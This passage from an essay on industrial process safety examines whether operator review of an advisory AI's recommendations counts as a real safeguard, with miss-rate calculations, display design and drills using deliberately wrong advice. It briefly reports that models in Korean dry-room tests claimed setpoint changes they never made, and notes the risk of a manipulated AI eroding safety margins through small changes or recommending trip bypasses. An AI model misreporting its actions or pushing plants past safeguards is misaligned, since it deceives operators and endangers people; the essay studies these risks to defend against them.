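In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a process automation consultant, regards the operator as the final barrier between an advisory AI's recommendation and its consequences, so the safety questions remain fairly familiar. He thinks the danger depends mainly on what an AI has the authority to change, and less on how capable it is. The Japanese guidelines likewise set less demanding requirements for an AI when a person makes the decision.

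But a reviewer often relies on the AI's own account of the plant, so a barrier in this everyday sense is not an independent protection layer. Koelemij himself warns that advice can influence how operators interpret alarms and understand the state of the process. If a faulty sensor leads the AI to a wrong recommendation, the operator sees the same faulty reading on the screen, which makes the recommendation look reasonable.

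The value of operator review depends on how often operators miss unsafe recommendations. Suppose an AI makes ten recommendations a year that would each drive the plant to its trip limit. If operators miss one in ten, the trip has to act once a year. If they miss half, it has to act five times a year, which is too often for the usual SIL ranges to apply. Even poor review helps, because without it the trip would have to act ten times a year.

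It would be a mistake to treat an operator's review of a recommendation and the same operator's response to an alarm as independent safeguards. Suppose an alarm sounds before the trip limit, and the plant assumes that operators fail to respond correctly one time in ten. Multiplying this by the failure rate of the review gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 trips a year. But an operator who has just approved a change may be slow to suspect that it caused the alarm. If that raises the chance of a wrong response to one in two, there would be 0.5 trips a year, five times as many as calculated.

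A cautious owner would therefore give human review no credit in the safety calculation until tests at the plant show how many bad recommendations operators catch. The review is still worth having, as long as nobody uses it to justify weakening a trip or omitting a runtime check.

Koelemij also argues that an AI should have no authority to change trip settings or bypass safeguards. The same rule makes sense for advice, because an AI that cannot bypass a trip could still recommend a bypass during a difficult start-up, and a tired operator might agree. The plant should exclude such recommendations and leave bypasses to its normal approval procedure.

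### Designing the review

A recommendation should come with reasons the operator can check. "Reduce steam by 2 per cent to save energy" gives the operator nothing to check. If the screen shows the feed analysis behind the recommendation and the time of the sample, an operator who knows the feed has changed since then can see that the advice is out of date. Written explanations are less useful if a language model composes them separately from the calculation. In the Korean dry-room tests, models reported setpoint changes they had never made, and an invented reason could also sound convincing.

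Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest a "what if" display that shows the likely consequences of following the advice. It would help to show the consequences of doing nothing next to them. A model as fast as those in COMPAS could calculate both within seconds. But a prediction from the model that made the recommendation will nearly always support it. The operator could check that prediction against a separate effect check, or even a simple mass balance. After a change is made, the screen can compare the prediction with what the plant does, so that the operator can reverse the change if it isn't working as expected.

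The display should also show how far the settings have moved in total. Koelemij warns that a manipulated AI could reduce a plant's safety margin through many small changes that each seem plausible. An unintentional error can have the same effect, as happened with the drifting targets on Column A. An operator who approves a half-degree reduction every shift may not realise that the temperature has fallen by 10 degrees in 20 shifts.

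Every recommendation needs a time limit, because the plant keeps changing while the operator decides. Advice that only saves energy can lapse, but doing nothing about a fault may be dangerous. In the second scenario on the formaldehyde simulator, the backup nitrogen supply takes two minutes to start while the tank pressure keeps falling. If the pressure would reach the shutdown limit in six minutes, the operator has at most four minutes to decide.

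If the operator hasn't answered by the deadline, the system could reduce the pump power to slow the fall in pressure and gain time. But a default that takes effect without the operator's decision is a closed-loop action, even if the rest of the system is advisory, and it needs the same automatic checks as any other. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulator setup in which participants had to acknowledge a suggestion before following it. Requiring acknowledgement creates a record that someone agreed, but it doesn't help if nobody responds.

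The most direct way to find out whether operators check the AI's recommendations is to run drills that include wrong advice. A plant could do this on a training simulator, mixing a few harmful recommendations with many good ones. The harmful ones should include values that would be reasonable at other times, such as more steam on a hot afternoon. The plant should also count how many good recommendations operators reject, since an operator who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

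Suppose 20 operators each face four harmful recommendations a year in drills and together catch 60 of the 80. The estimated miss rate is 25 per cent, and the true rate probably lies between about 16 and 35 per cent. That is clearly worse than HSE's one-in-ten failure rate for responding to an alarm. Operators who know they are in a drill will be more alert than usual, so the miss rate in daily operation is probably higher.

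Evonik Oxeno could use such results before connecting COMPAS directly to the control system. If operators catch most harmful recommendations, engineers need to find out how and build automatic checks that catch the same errors. If operators catch very few, closing the loop would remove little protection, but the plant would need better automatic checks even in advisory mode.
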